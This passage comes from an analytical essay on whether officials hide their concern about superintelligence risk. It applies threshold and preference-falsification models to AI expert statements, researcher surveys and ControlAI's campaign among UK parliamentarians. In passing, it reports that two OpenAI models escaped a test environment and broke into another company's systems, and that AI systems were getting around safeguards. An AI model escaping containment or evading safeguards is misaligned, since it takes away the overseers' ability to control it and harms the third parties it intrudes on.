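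Kuran replied that the theory does predict that revolutions will take people by surprise. If people hide their opinions, neither the government nor its opponents can tell how close the government is to collapse. Sixteen months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini privately doubted that the Shah would fall, and in May 1978 the Shah's wife asked who Khomeini was. Kuran's *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995) argued that such surprises will continue. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* made the same point about any country where repression keeps people from expressing their political preferences.

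This only partly answers the objection, because other theories also predict surprise. If officials had never thought about superintelligence and one frightening week changed their minds, their sudden speeches would surprise everyone too, so the surprise would not be evidence that they had been hiding anything.

The theory is easier to test in particular cases. If a trustworthy confidential poll taken before a burst of speeches found that few of the speakers were worried, that would count heavily against a preference cascade. So would evidence that the speakers were all responding to the same news and would have spoken whatever their colleagues did. Granovetter said that his model is in effect falsified when most thresholds are 0 or 100 percent, because people are not responding to one another in that case.

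Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than teachers with it. Similarly, legislators who are retiring or hold safe seats should tend to speak before equally worried colleagues who face close elections. If they don't speak first, fear of a penalty probably isn't what kept the others quiet.

David Dozier tested a threshold model using records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. He estimated how thresholds depended on the women's characteristics in 18 villages, then predicted adoption in the other five. When his equations explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, the model predicted far better than standard methods. But Granovetter warned that some of the characteristics could not have been measured in advance.

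*When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) used computer simulations to test whether Kuran's theory can explain why political cascades are possible but rare. Simulations can show that the theory is coherent, but not that it describes real people. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) used real coup attempts and their success rates to separate the incentive to overthrow a government from the feasibility of doing so. Legislatures have no comparable record of failed attempts to break a silence, because nobody records it when an official almost speaks.

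What people say afterward is a poor substitute. Kuran noted that after a revolution, it is prudent for people to exaggerate their part in it and to claim they lost faith in the old order earlier than they did. Officials who join a popular cause late have a similar reason to say they had been worried for years.

### Conditional pledges

The first chamber of ten stayed quiet because nobody was willing to speak second, though all ten would have been happy to speak together. A conditional pledge removes this obstacle. It works like the joint letter that an aide could circulate to Marsh and Reid, but for a larger group. A trusted clerk collects signatures and publishes the statement only when enough people have signed. American states use the same device in the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, which takes effect only once states with a majority of electoral votes have joined.

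The result depends on how many signatures the pledge requires. An official will sign if the required number guarantees enough company.

| Signatures required | Ten worried officials (0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9) | Three worried officials (0, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One signs; the clerk publishes nothing | Two sign, and the third speaks after publication |
| 3 | Three sign, and the other seven follow after publication | All three sign; nobody follows |
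| 5 | Five sign, and the other five follow after publication | Three sign; the clerk publishes nothing |
| 10 | All ten sign | Three sign; the clerk publishes nothing |

A pledge that requires k signatures succeeds if at least k people have thresholds of k − 1 or less. The organizer doesn't know the thresholds, so choosing k is partly guesswork. A better design would let each official tell the clerk how many companions they need. The clerk could then publish the names of the largest group in which everyone has enough companions, even if a gap in the thresholds would have stopped the officials from speaking in turn. That group would be all ten officials in the first chamber and all three in the second.

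Pledges could also make agreement more informative. If officials sign without seeing who else has signed, they can't copy one another. Each signature then reflects a separate judgment, though the same briefing may have shaped them all.

But somebody has to organize the pledge. Kuran observed that people could discover hidden discontent by polling their fellow citizens but rarely do, because polls take time and money and most of the benefit goes to others. The same is true of collecting signatures. An advocacy group might be willing to do this work, but officials would have to trust it with a list of names that opponents and reporters would want to see. If the list leaked after two people had signed, an official with a threshold of 9 would be in the position she had tried to avoid.

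Some signatures might also mean very little. An official who wanted to please a visiting campaigner could sign a pledge that required 200 names, confident that it would never get them.

If a pledge needs five signatures and gets only three, it fails in a way that protects the signers, but their colleagues never find out how few signed. The organizers do know, and they have a reason to keep it to themselves if they are campaigning on the claim that many officials are secretly worried.

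## What a mass expert statement could change

A pledge among officials works only if officials are willing to sign it. Campaigners can instead collect signatures from people outside government, who usually have less to lose, and hope that officials notice. The Center for AI Safety did this in May 2023 with its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers working in AI signed it (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*).

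The signatories included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. Yann LeCun, who had shared a Turing Award with them and led Meta's AI research, did not. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader of Meta had signed and that the organizers had verified signatories by email or personal contact.

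The Center for AI Safety wrote in the preamble to its statement that it hoped to make concerns about AI catastrophe easier to voice and to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures shared them. It did not promise that the statement would have these effects among officials.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He said even people in AI commonly believed there were just a handful of "doomers", when many of their peers were privately concerned. That is a claim of pluralistic ignorance, though about the AI industry, not legislatures. The order in which people signed also suggests a threshold process. The organizers first approached a few prominent experts, including Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely. The statement then reached several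 major AI companies, where some employees signed. An engineer who would not have signed first may have been willing to follow Hinton. But nobody measured beforehand what the engineers believed about one another, and Hendrycks was describing the success of his own project.

### What signatories had to agree to

Two months earlier, another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed, including Elon Musk, but few came from the leading AI companies. Employees who signed were asking their company to halt its main project. The May statement proposed no policy, so Altman could sign it and keep building AI. Hendrycks told Roose that he had kept it short to unite people who disagreed about the details, and that a menu of 30 possible interventions would have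 diluted the message. But a signature on the statement shows very little about what the signatory wants a government to do.

Later organizers made firmer demands. In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. The following month, the *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. Turning Point USA, a conservative activist group, reported more than 29,000 signatures. Hinton and Bengio also signed this statement, along with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson. An official can learn more from such a list about the breadth of support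 than about what specialists think.

In June 2026 the chief executives who had signed the 2023 statement asked Congress for something much narrower, a law requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA so that nobody could use them to build a biological weapon (Quartz, 2026). This public request matched their private worry quite well. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that almost all AI leaders name a killer pathogen when its journalists privately ask which risk worries them most.

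The 2023 statement named extinction but requested nothing in particular. In their letter of July 28, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their request was specific, but they described the danger more vaguely than the 2023 statement had, writing that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

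Soares complained that the letter played down the danger. In a critique reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, he objected to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected that readers were supposed to think of models breaking out of secure enclosures, while signatories could privately mean machines that replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, arguing that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer people. But as when Helen Marsh only hints at her fear to Tom Reid, over a thousand people can sign an ambiguous letter without making it common knowledge that they fear extinction.

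Nearly a quarter of the signatories signed anonymously, despite endorsements of the letter from both Anthropic and OpenAI. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the day of publication, when 267 of its 1,134 entries were anonymous. Some people may dislike seeing their names online. But if employees still saw a risk in signing even though their own chief executive had signed, a list of public signatures will understate how many people agree.

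### Five ways a statement could affect officials

Suppose Marsh reads the 2023 statement and gives a speech about AI catastrophe a month later. She may have concluded from the statement that more of her colleagues shared her fear than she had thought, which is the shared-concern explanation.

Or she may never have thought about superintelligence until she saw that Hinton and Bengio were afraid of it. They know more about AI than she does, so the statement persuaded her to worry too.

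A third possibility is that she was already worried and had a fair idea of how many colleagues were, but didn't want to sound eccentric. In that case the statement gave her cover, because she can now quote two Turing Award winners, and anyone who laughs at the idea is also laughing at them.

The statement may also have done no more than put AI in the news, so that reporters asked her about extinction for a week and she prepared an answer. Or she may have been planning the speech since the spring, in which case the statement had no effect on her.

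| How the statement works | Private opinion about AI | Estimate of how many colleagues are worried | Willingness to speak | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals shared concern | No change | Rises toward the true number | Rises among officials who were already worried | Long, since officials remember what they learned about colleagues |
| Persuades | Worry rises | May rise, because officials expect colleagues to be persuaded too | Rises, including among officials who had not been worried | Lasts until other experts or events change their minds |
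| Gives cover | No change | No change at first | Rises among worried officials, who quote the experts | Lasts as long as the experts are respected |
| Draws attention | Little change | May rise briefly with the headlines | Rises while reporters and constituents are asking | Weeks |
| Has no effect | No change | No change | No change beyond the existing trend | None |

Most of these predictions concern things that officials don't disclose. A speech by itself fits the first four rows. A rise in officials' estimates of their colleagues' worry isn't conclusive either, because persuasion could produce it. A researcher needs to know whether the officials who spoke were worried before the statement to tell shared concern from persuasion, and what they guessed about their colleagues to tell it from cover. The mechanisms can also combine, since a statement might persuade one legislator and give cover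 to another.

Governments' own words offer some evidence that expert statements give them cover. Twenty-two leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on September 21, 2026, and cited "leading scientists and executives" in support of their warning. They also wrote, "To realise AI's potential, industry, governments and society must act now." The employees had begun a sentence in July with almost the same words, though they went on to write that society "may need the option to buy time". Whoever drafted the governments' text had very probably read the employees' letter.

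The borrowed wording shows that the letter reached these governments, but not whether it changed anyone's opinion. The leaders didn't mention extinction, but they did cite recent cases of AI systems getting around safeguards and gaining access to real systems, which could have alarmed them without the letter. On the same day, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre (2026) in *Statement*.

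Two days later, Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the council that the companies' leaders were warning that disaster prevention could not be left to them. He added, "We cannot ignore them because they are right" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He used them as cover and also declared that he agreed with them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke at the same meeting and rejected any new global structure to constrain AI. The testimony had no visible effect on his public position. The same warning can therefore give cover to an official whose government is already sympathetic without helping one whose president has taken the other side.

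There is also a little evidence on whether official attention lasts. On November 9, seven weeks after the September call, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway joined France and ten AI companies in Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). They committed to common methods for evaluating advanced models and listed loss of control among the risks. Seven weeks is longer than a burst of headlines usually lasts. However, diplomats tend to keep a process going once it has started, and only five of the 20 countries from September were on the November list when it came out.

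### What scientists' signatures reveal about officials

The shared-concern explanation has a problem here, because Marsh can't learn from Hinton's signature what the other 99 senators think. Ted Lieu was the only member of Congress among the prominent signatories at the top of the 2023 list.

Marsh can still raise her estimate of how many colleagues are worried, but not for the reason the explanation requires. Suppose she guesses that five colleagues are worried and 94 are not, and she expects the statement to persuade one in ten of the 94. Her estimate then rises from five to about 14. That is closer to the true number, which was 40 before anyone signed, but only because she expects the statement to change minds. She still doesn't know that 35 more colleagues than she guessed were already worried.

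The problem is much smaller for the people Hendrycks was talking about, because the signatories and the audience are both AI researchers. The July 2026 letter seems to have worked this way, at least on observers. The post by thezvi treats the number of signatures as evidence that support was stronger than people had thought. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, published more hopeful odds for the future largely in response to the letter. Both revised their beliefs about what employees thought, which is the kind of revision premise 4 requires of officials.

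A defender of expert statements has a good reply. An official doesn't need to learn what colleagues think if the statement makes it less costly to speak, and a public statement does this for every official at once, in plain view of all of them. In the game between Marsh and Reid, each would gain 3 if both spoke but lose 6 by speaking alone, so a 40 percent chance that the other was worried kept both silent. Now suppose hundreds of scientists sign a warning, so that an official who speaks alone looks early instead of eccentric and loses only 1.5. If Marsh expects Reid to speak if he is worried, her expected payoff from speaking is

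3 × 0.4 − 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

She speaks, although she has learned nothing about Reid's opinion.

It matters that the warning is public. If the scientists had written to Marsh alone, her risk would be lower, but Reid would still face a loss of 6 and keep quiet, so she would be certain to lose 1.5 by speaking. Because the statement was on every front page, she knows that his risk has fallen too, and that he knows hers has. This makes the lower penalty common knowledge, but not their worry.

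This reply preserves a role for the expert statement but gives up much of the shared-concern explanation. Neither official had underestimated the other's concern, and the statement corrected nobody's estimate, so premises 3 and 4 play no part. According to the reply, the officials spoke because the statement gave them cover. Shared concern can matter later, once Marsh and Reid have spoken, because their colleagues then learn directly from them what they think. On this view, the experts prompt the first officials to speak but can't supply the information that leads others to follow.

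The claim that every official would have less to lose by speaking is also too generous. A statement from experts can reduce ridicule, but it can't placate an angry donor. Suppose ridicule accounts for 5 of the 6 points that Marsh would lose by speaking alone, and an angry donor for the other 1. If the experts remove nine-tenths of the ridicule, her loss falls to 1.5, as in the example. Another official who faces 1 point of ridicule and 5 of donor anger would still lose 5.1. If Marsh thinks half of her worried colleagues are in that position, the chance that Reid will speak falls to 20 percent, and her expected payoff is 3 × 0.2 − 1.5 × 0.8, or −0.6. She goes back to being silent, even though she would still lose only 1.5 by speaking alone.

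The record after May 2023 doesn't suggest that the penalty for speaking out fell much. A year later, the Senate's road map barely mentioned existential risk, and in 2025 members of Congress were still praising Soares's book only in private. Either the statement did too little to reduce the penalty or officials were hiding less worry than the advocates believed.

### How many people didn't sign

Officials who see a list of 350 signatories can't tell whether it represents most of the field or a small minority, because nobody publishes the names of people who saw the text and declined to sign. Even if all 350 had been among the roughly 20,000 researchers whom the group AI Impacts later invited to take a survey, they would have made up less than 2 percent of those invited.

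Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, estimated the share of each company's employees who signed the July 2026 letter by dividing its signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn. He got 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google and its DeepMind division, or about 4 percent overall. The other 96 percent did not necessarily disagree with the letter. Many may not have seen it on its first day, and the totals include people in jobs such as sales and recruitment. Anthropic employees may also have felt some pressure to sign, because the chief executive and several co-founders had done so. The percentages are a rough floor for open support and weak evidence of what the other employees believe.

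Surveys of researchers should do better, since they also count people who aren't worried, but their results look contradictory. AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and half of the 2,778 respondents put it at 5 percent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But when a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers "What worries you most about AI?", only about 3 percent named existential risk. Karanam, who coded most of the answers, calls this a corrective to media hype about extinction. The most common answers were malicious use, at 10.6 percent, and misuse, at 9.9 percent.

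The two surveys measured different things. A researcher might think there is a 5 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction and be almost certain that it will flood elections with false stories. She could sincerely answer "misinformation" to UCL, count among AI Impacts' worried half and sign the 2023 statement. A person's biggest worry is often the most likely or the nearest one, so UCL's question doesn't measure how many researchers consider extinction a serious possibility. How much they think about extinction can't be learned from AI Impacts' question.

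UCL's survey also split worries about AI catastrophe across several categories. A further 4.0 percent of answers concerned alignment and control, meaning whether advanced AI will act on human values and stay under human direction. Fear that terrorists would use AI to make a pandemic would presumably have been counted as malicious use, along with fear of ordinary fraud, and Karanam reports that few respondents gave details. The 3 percent therefore understates, by an unknown amount, the share whose main worry was some kind of catastrophe.

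The AI Impacts figure has problems in the other direction. For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many were written from the perspective of AI doomers. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders who had supported campaigns on AI's existential risks. Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, replied that at least one survey should cover whether researchers are concerned about the risk.

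About 14 percent of the people AI Impacts invited responded. The share of all invitees who would have given a probability of 5 percent or more could be anywhere from about 7 percent, if none of the nonrespondents would have, to about 93 percent, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much the result depends on who chose to answer. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored her invitation, suspected that people keen to have their voices heard were more likely to reply. Such people are also more likely to sign open letters.

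A third survey shows how much the definition of catastrophe matters. According to Axios, 272 researchers put the chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 12 percent, even with efforts to reduce the risk. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so a cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify if it did enough damage. An official who quoted the 12 percent as the chance of extinction would be badly wrong, and a well-briefed opponent could use the mistake to discredit her. How well citing experts protects an official therefore depends on how well she understands what they said.

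### Warnings from companies that sell AI

Roose noted in 2023 that it was unusual for industry leaders to argue that the technology they were racing to build posed grave risks. Their signatures added credibility because they knew the systems well, but also gave critics a reason to discount the whole statement, since a company that says its product could end humanity is also advertising the product's power. Others, later including Senator Ted Cruz, suspected the companies of wanting rules that would shut out competitors.

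The executives' requests don't settle the matter. The 2023 statement committed them to nothing. The screening law they requested in June 2026 would apply to companies that make synthetic DNA, not to AI companies, though executives from some of the DNA companies signed too. The July letter is harder to explain as marketing, because its signatories wanted governments to be able to slow their employers down. But it did the companies no immediate harm, and a slowdown that applied equally to all of them might suit one that was already ahead.

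In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the July letter, rejected the charges of hype and regulatory capture. He wrote that he signed because he agreed with the letter, and that he believed everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He suspected that critics looked for ulterior motives partly because they would find it disturbing if the signatories meant what they said. But he can vouch only for people he knows, and an executive can be sincerely afraid and still want favorable rules.

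Comparing what executives say in public and in private would be more revealing. If the warnings were marketing, executives should sound more frightened in public than in private. Jacob Coxon reported the opposite when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a post quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but expressed fear to him. Axios also found AI leaders more careful in public. If both are right, executives have been understating their fear. That is preference falsification by some of the people whose signatures were supposed to end preference falsification among officials. But Coxon was one disaffected employee, and an executive who confides in a journalist knows that the remark may reach the public.

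Even if the suspicion is false, it hurts officials who need cover. If half of Marsh's chamber thinks that AI companies are drumming up business, quoting Altman will invite the ridicule she is trying to avoid. She would be safer quoting people with no product to sell. On September 16, 2026, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, signed an open letter expressing "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development. Mathematicians urged the society to declare an emergency, and almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026). If the society declared an emergency, Marsh could quote a national academy instead of a list of names.

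## UK parliamentarians who signed a statement on extinction risk

Helen Marsh would learn more about her colleagues' opinions from their own signatures than from a scientist's. In late 2024, ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, began asking UK parliamentarians to sign a statement that mentions extinction. By May 2026, 125 had signed.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes the campaign as a bet on common knowledge. She mostly seems to mean that enough people should hear about the risk for the news to spread without ControlAI's help, which requires only shared knowledge. Andrea (2026), also of ControlAI, came closer to the technical sense in a reply to a reader, writing that the group wants people to "know that other people know about this risk". A public list of names could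 help them know this.

### From a cold email to a public list

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started. Its staff emailed members of the House of Commons (MPs), the unelected House of Lords (peers) and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and kept emailing until they got an answer. Those who agreed to meet got a 45-minute briefing, usually from two people.

García Martínez learned to begin by handing over the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* rather than asserting that AI could cause extinction. If she began with the assertion, the listener would ask how, and she felt she lacked the authority to make the case alone. She explained who Hinton and Bengio were, pointed out the heads of the big AI companies, and waited while the parliamentarian read the names. She then explained why such people were worried and asked for a signature and an introduction to a colleague.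 ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page displays the supporters' names and invites other members to have their "name and face" added.

The statement is milder than its reputation. It begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and chief executives have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then praises specialized AI, says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. A signatory can therefore agree that famous people have warned of extinction, which is true, without saying that she fears it herself. Labour members could also sign without defying their party, because Labour had made the promise. A Labour signatory made that argument in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025),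 though the article went further than the statement and proposed making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal.

### The word "extinction"

When ControlAI first showed the text to some MPs and staffers, they all gave the same warning: "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." García Martínez found this discouraging and at times believed it. The prediction was wrong, and it is the best evidence from the UK for premise 3, that officials underestimate their colleagues' concern.

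But the people García Martínez asked were predicting what members would sign, not what they privately thought. Someone who believed that dozens of MPs were terrified but would all hide it would have made the same prediction. García Martínez doesn't report how many people she asked, and a single signature was enough to refute the prediction that nobody would sign. A prediction that hardly any MPs would sign would have been roughly right, since about 46 of the 650 (7 percent) had signed by May 2026.

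Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, writes that its staff often meet lawmakers who have never heard of the risks of superintelligence, and leave with their support. Miotti said in December 2025 that most lawmakers still hadn't heard of these risks, according to *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (Friedman, 2025). Premise 1 is false for the lawmakers Miotti describes meeting, because before the briefing persuaded them they had no concern to hide or for colleagues to underestimate.

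Campaigners seeking donations have a reason to say that they change minds, but the details of their meetings make it unlikely that members were generally hiding an existing fear. A worried member might still have listened as if the idea were new to her until she was sure that nobody would laugh. García Martínez met a staffer who thought ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones", and a parliamentarian who was confident that a company's board would stop any dangerous AI system, because "that is what boards are for". Others were surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive its users, which people who had quietly feared superintelligence for years would probably have known.

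Comparing the peers and MPs who signed gives a rough check on premise 2, the fear of a penalty. Peers never face an election, so if fear of voters kept members quiet, peers should have signed much more readily than MPs. MPs were 42 percent of the people in García Martínez's first 140 briefings, and peers were 35 percent. By May 2026 each group made up about 37 percent of the signatories. Peers therefore signed slightly more readily, but they may have had more time to read about AI. Fear of voters was apparently not a large obstacle to signing this text, though peers can still fear looking foolish to other peers.

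### Did the list grow by itself?

García Martínez describes three phases of growth, which match what a participant in a threshold process would see. The first supporters were hard to find because taking a stance alone felt riskier. The number then rose steadily from about 10 to 40 or 50 as the briefings continued. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, MPs found it easier to join when they saw people they trusted getting involved, and growth became "non-linear". In early 2026 she wrote that the message was spreading faster and faster.

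The published totals fit her account only up to the end of 2025. The May 2025 figure below is an estimate based on her report that a third of the 70 or so parliamentarians she had briefed by then had signed. The December figure comes from *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation* (Hersey, 2025), and the May 2026 figure from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza).

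| Date | Supporters | New supporters per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (systematic briefings begin) | 0 | |
| Mid-May 2025 | About 24 | 4 |
| December 9, 2025 | Just over 100 | 11 |
| May 5, 2026 | 125 | 5 |

The rate of sign-ups nearly tripled during 2025 and then halved. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as "more than 125" at the end of July 2026. ControlAI may have run out of parliamentarians who were easy to persuade. It may also have put less effort into recruiting them, since Andrea wrote that 2026 was the year to turn the UK campaign's momentum into policy, and the group was expanding in other countries.

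Extra briefings don't seem to explain the acceleration in 2025. García Martínez gave her first 70 briefings in less than seven months of systematic work and her next 70 in about nine months. lgonza says roughly three staff work on UK parliamentary advocacy, but doesn't say how that number has changed.

The share of parliamentarians who signed after a meeting rose. It was one in three in May 2025, and by May 2026 it was about 48.5 percent for the whole campaign, excluding those who were already supporters. At that rate, 160 first meetings would have produced about 78 signatures. The first 70 meetings account for about 23 of these, which leaves 55 from the other 90, or around 60 percent. This estimate is approximate because the two published rates may not count quite the same people and some early contacts may have signed months later.

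A longer list of colleagues could have reassured wavering members, as García Martínez believes. But she had also been refining her pitch for a year, and members introduced by a friend were probably more sympathetic than those who had answered a cold email. News in the second half of 2025 also helped, including Soares and Yudkowsky's book and the October call for a ban on superintelligence. García Martínez also mentions sexualized deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. All of these would raise the signing rate, and nobody kept records that could separate their effects.

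If meetings account for about 78 signatures, then about 47 of the 125 supporters, more than a third, signed without being persuaded in one. lgonza mentions people who signed by email, and others who signed in person before the meeting had started. ControlAI's UK subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to their representatives, but lgonza estimates that these explain only about five to ten signatures. If any UK politicians were already worried and waiting for others to sign, they are most likely to be among these 47 or so. But some of the group may have followed a colleague's lead without much thought, or read about AI in the newspaper. No published account identifies these signatories separately or gives their reasons.

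Two supporters cited the coalition in articles they wrote after signing. The Labour signatory who wrote in LabourList mentioned not being alone and cited the coalition of more than 100. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who became the campaign's most active supporter, cited it in PoliticsHome. These articles show members using the list as political cover when they argue in public, but not that the list led them to sign.

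### Eight other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's recruitment with that of eight other UK campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient. They disclose a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI supplied data and commented on a draft. They published their figures for others to criticize, which makes it possible to check the conclusion.

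Several of the comparisons are loose. Greenpeace's campaign collected pledges from voters, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up local councillors, and the Conservative Environment Network asked MPs to join a caucus. The rate of 94 parliamentarians a year also depends on the starting date. lgonza counts 16 months from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, and counting from then would lower the rate to about 75.

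Who is counted matters more. ControlAI's total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, while the total for the People's Pledge, which campaigned in 2011 for a referendum on EU membership, includes only MPs. Counting only MPs for every campaign changes the ranking.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Period | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour (a climate and nature bill) | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
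| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask (a climate change law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

By this measure, ControlAI only matched Zero Hour, the campaign that lgonza considers most similar to it, and recruited MPs less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. The claim about efficiency is also doubtful. ControlAI recruited about 31 parliamentarians a year for each full-time advocate. Zero Hour recruited about 45 a year with one or two advocates, so its rate per advocate was between about 22 and 45.

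In fairness to ControlAI, more than half of its briefings were with people who weren't MPs, and the other campaigns had easier subjects. Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour began. Polls showed 61 percent support for an EU referendum before the People's Pledge launched, and Boris Johnson signed it within ten days. The Big Ask asked MPs to sign an early day motion, which is a very easy way to express formal support. It is still impressive that ControlAI kept pace with an established climate campaign on a subject most members had barely heard of. lgonza rates ControlAI's request as demanding, which seems too generous because the statement attributes the alarming part to other people.

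The comparison also doesn't help explain why people signed. A campaign could recruit quickly because its pitch was persuasive or because many members had been waiting for someone to ask.

lgonza argues that ControlAI must have been the main cause of UK parliamentarians speaking out, since nothing similar had happened in other countries. That is plausible, but the UK was unusual in other ways, and some MPs took up the subject independently. Iqbal Mohamed secured a debate on AI safety in December 2025, and Shockat Adam spoke in it, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025). Neither is on ControlAI's list.

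### Speeches, an amendment and a bill

Signing takes a politician very little time, while a speech takes preparation and the speaker has to defend the claim in her own words. lgonza counts 20 public statements about extinction risk that came from ControlAI's briefings. Even if each was by a different signatory, only about one in six signatories had made one.

Some of those who spoke were blunt. Lord Fairfax, who signed the statement, opened a Lords debate on January 8, 2026, by asking the government to protect humanity from the risks of superintelligence, "including extinction", and said he feared there might be only five years to do it (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Three weeks later Lord Hunt, another signatory, opened a debate on an international moratorium. The Bishop of Hereford, also a signatory, urged the government to support one (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Hereford speaks in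 debate on establishing moratorium on super-intelligent AI* (2026)). These men, none of whom has to win an election, went well beyond the text they signed, which doesn't mention a moratorium.

A speech on January 8 by Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, bears on whether such people had been hiding a worry. He recalled that when he took his first university course on the subject in 1999, AGI was more of a thought experiment than a serious possibility, and he said the technology was moving far faster than anyone had expected (Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026)). He sounds like someone who changed his mind as the evidence changed. He also cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, so ControlAI was not his only source of alarm.

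In the Commons, Sobel and a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill on March 18, 2026. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency and require a report on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it. Sobel later urged the House of Lords to take the idea forward that autumn.

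On September 8 he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban the development of superintelligence in the UK, restrict the steps leading to it, and require the government to seek a global ban. People who broke the law could go to prison. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that ControlAI drafted the bill and that bills from individual members very rarely become law. Parliament scheduled the bill's next stage for November 13.

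*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it. This is the strongest sign that the earlier signatures were sincere. The letter asked for much more than the original statement, yet it drew about three-quarters as many signatures as the 93 from Westminster members on the statement, although the two groups don't overlap completely. If most of those members had signed in 2025 just to be polite to a visitor, far fewer should have been willing to call for a ban. But by September they also knew that many colleagues had signed, and two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment in July, so the letter can't show whether members had grown more worried or merely felt safer speaking out.

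The signatories' reasons for supporting the campaign also go beyond extinction. Sobel told the Commons that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and that Britain needed to "take back control". Baroness Berger, one of the campaign's leading supporters in the Lords, spoke to Ahmed about an existential threat, but she also complained that the UK relied on American and Chinese models, and wanted major investment in British AI as well as safeguards. Marsh could misread the list by assuming that everyone on it shared her particular fear.

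### Who did not sign

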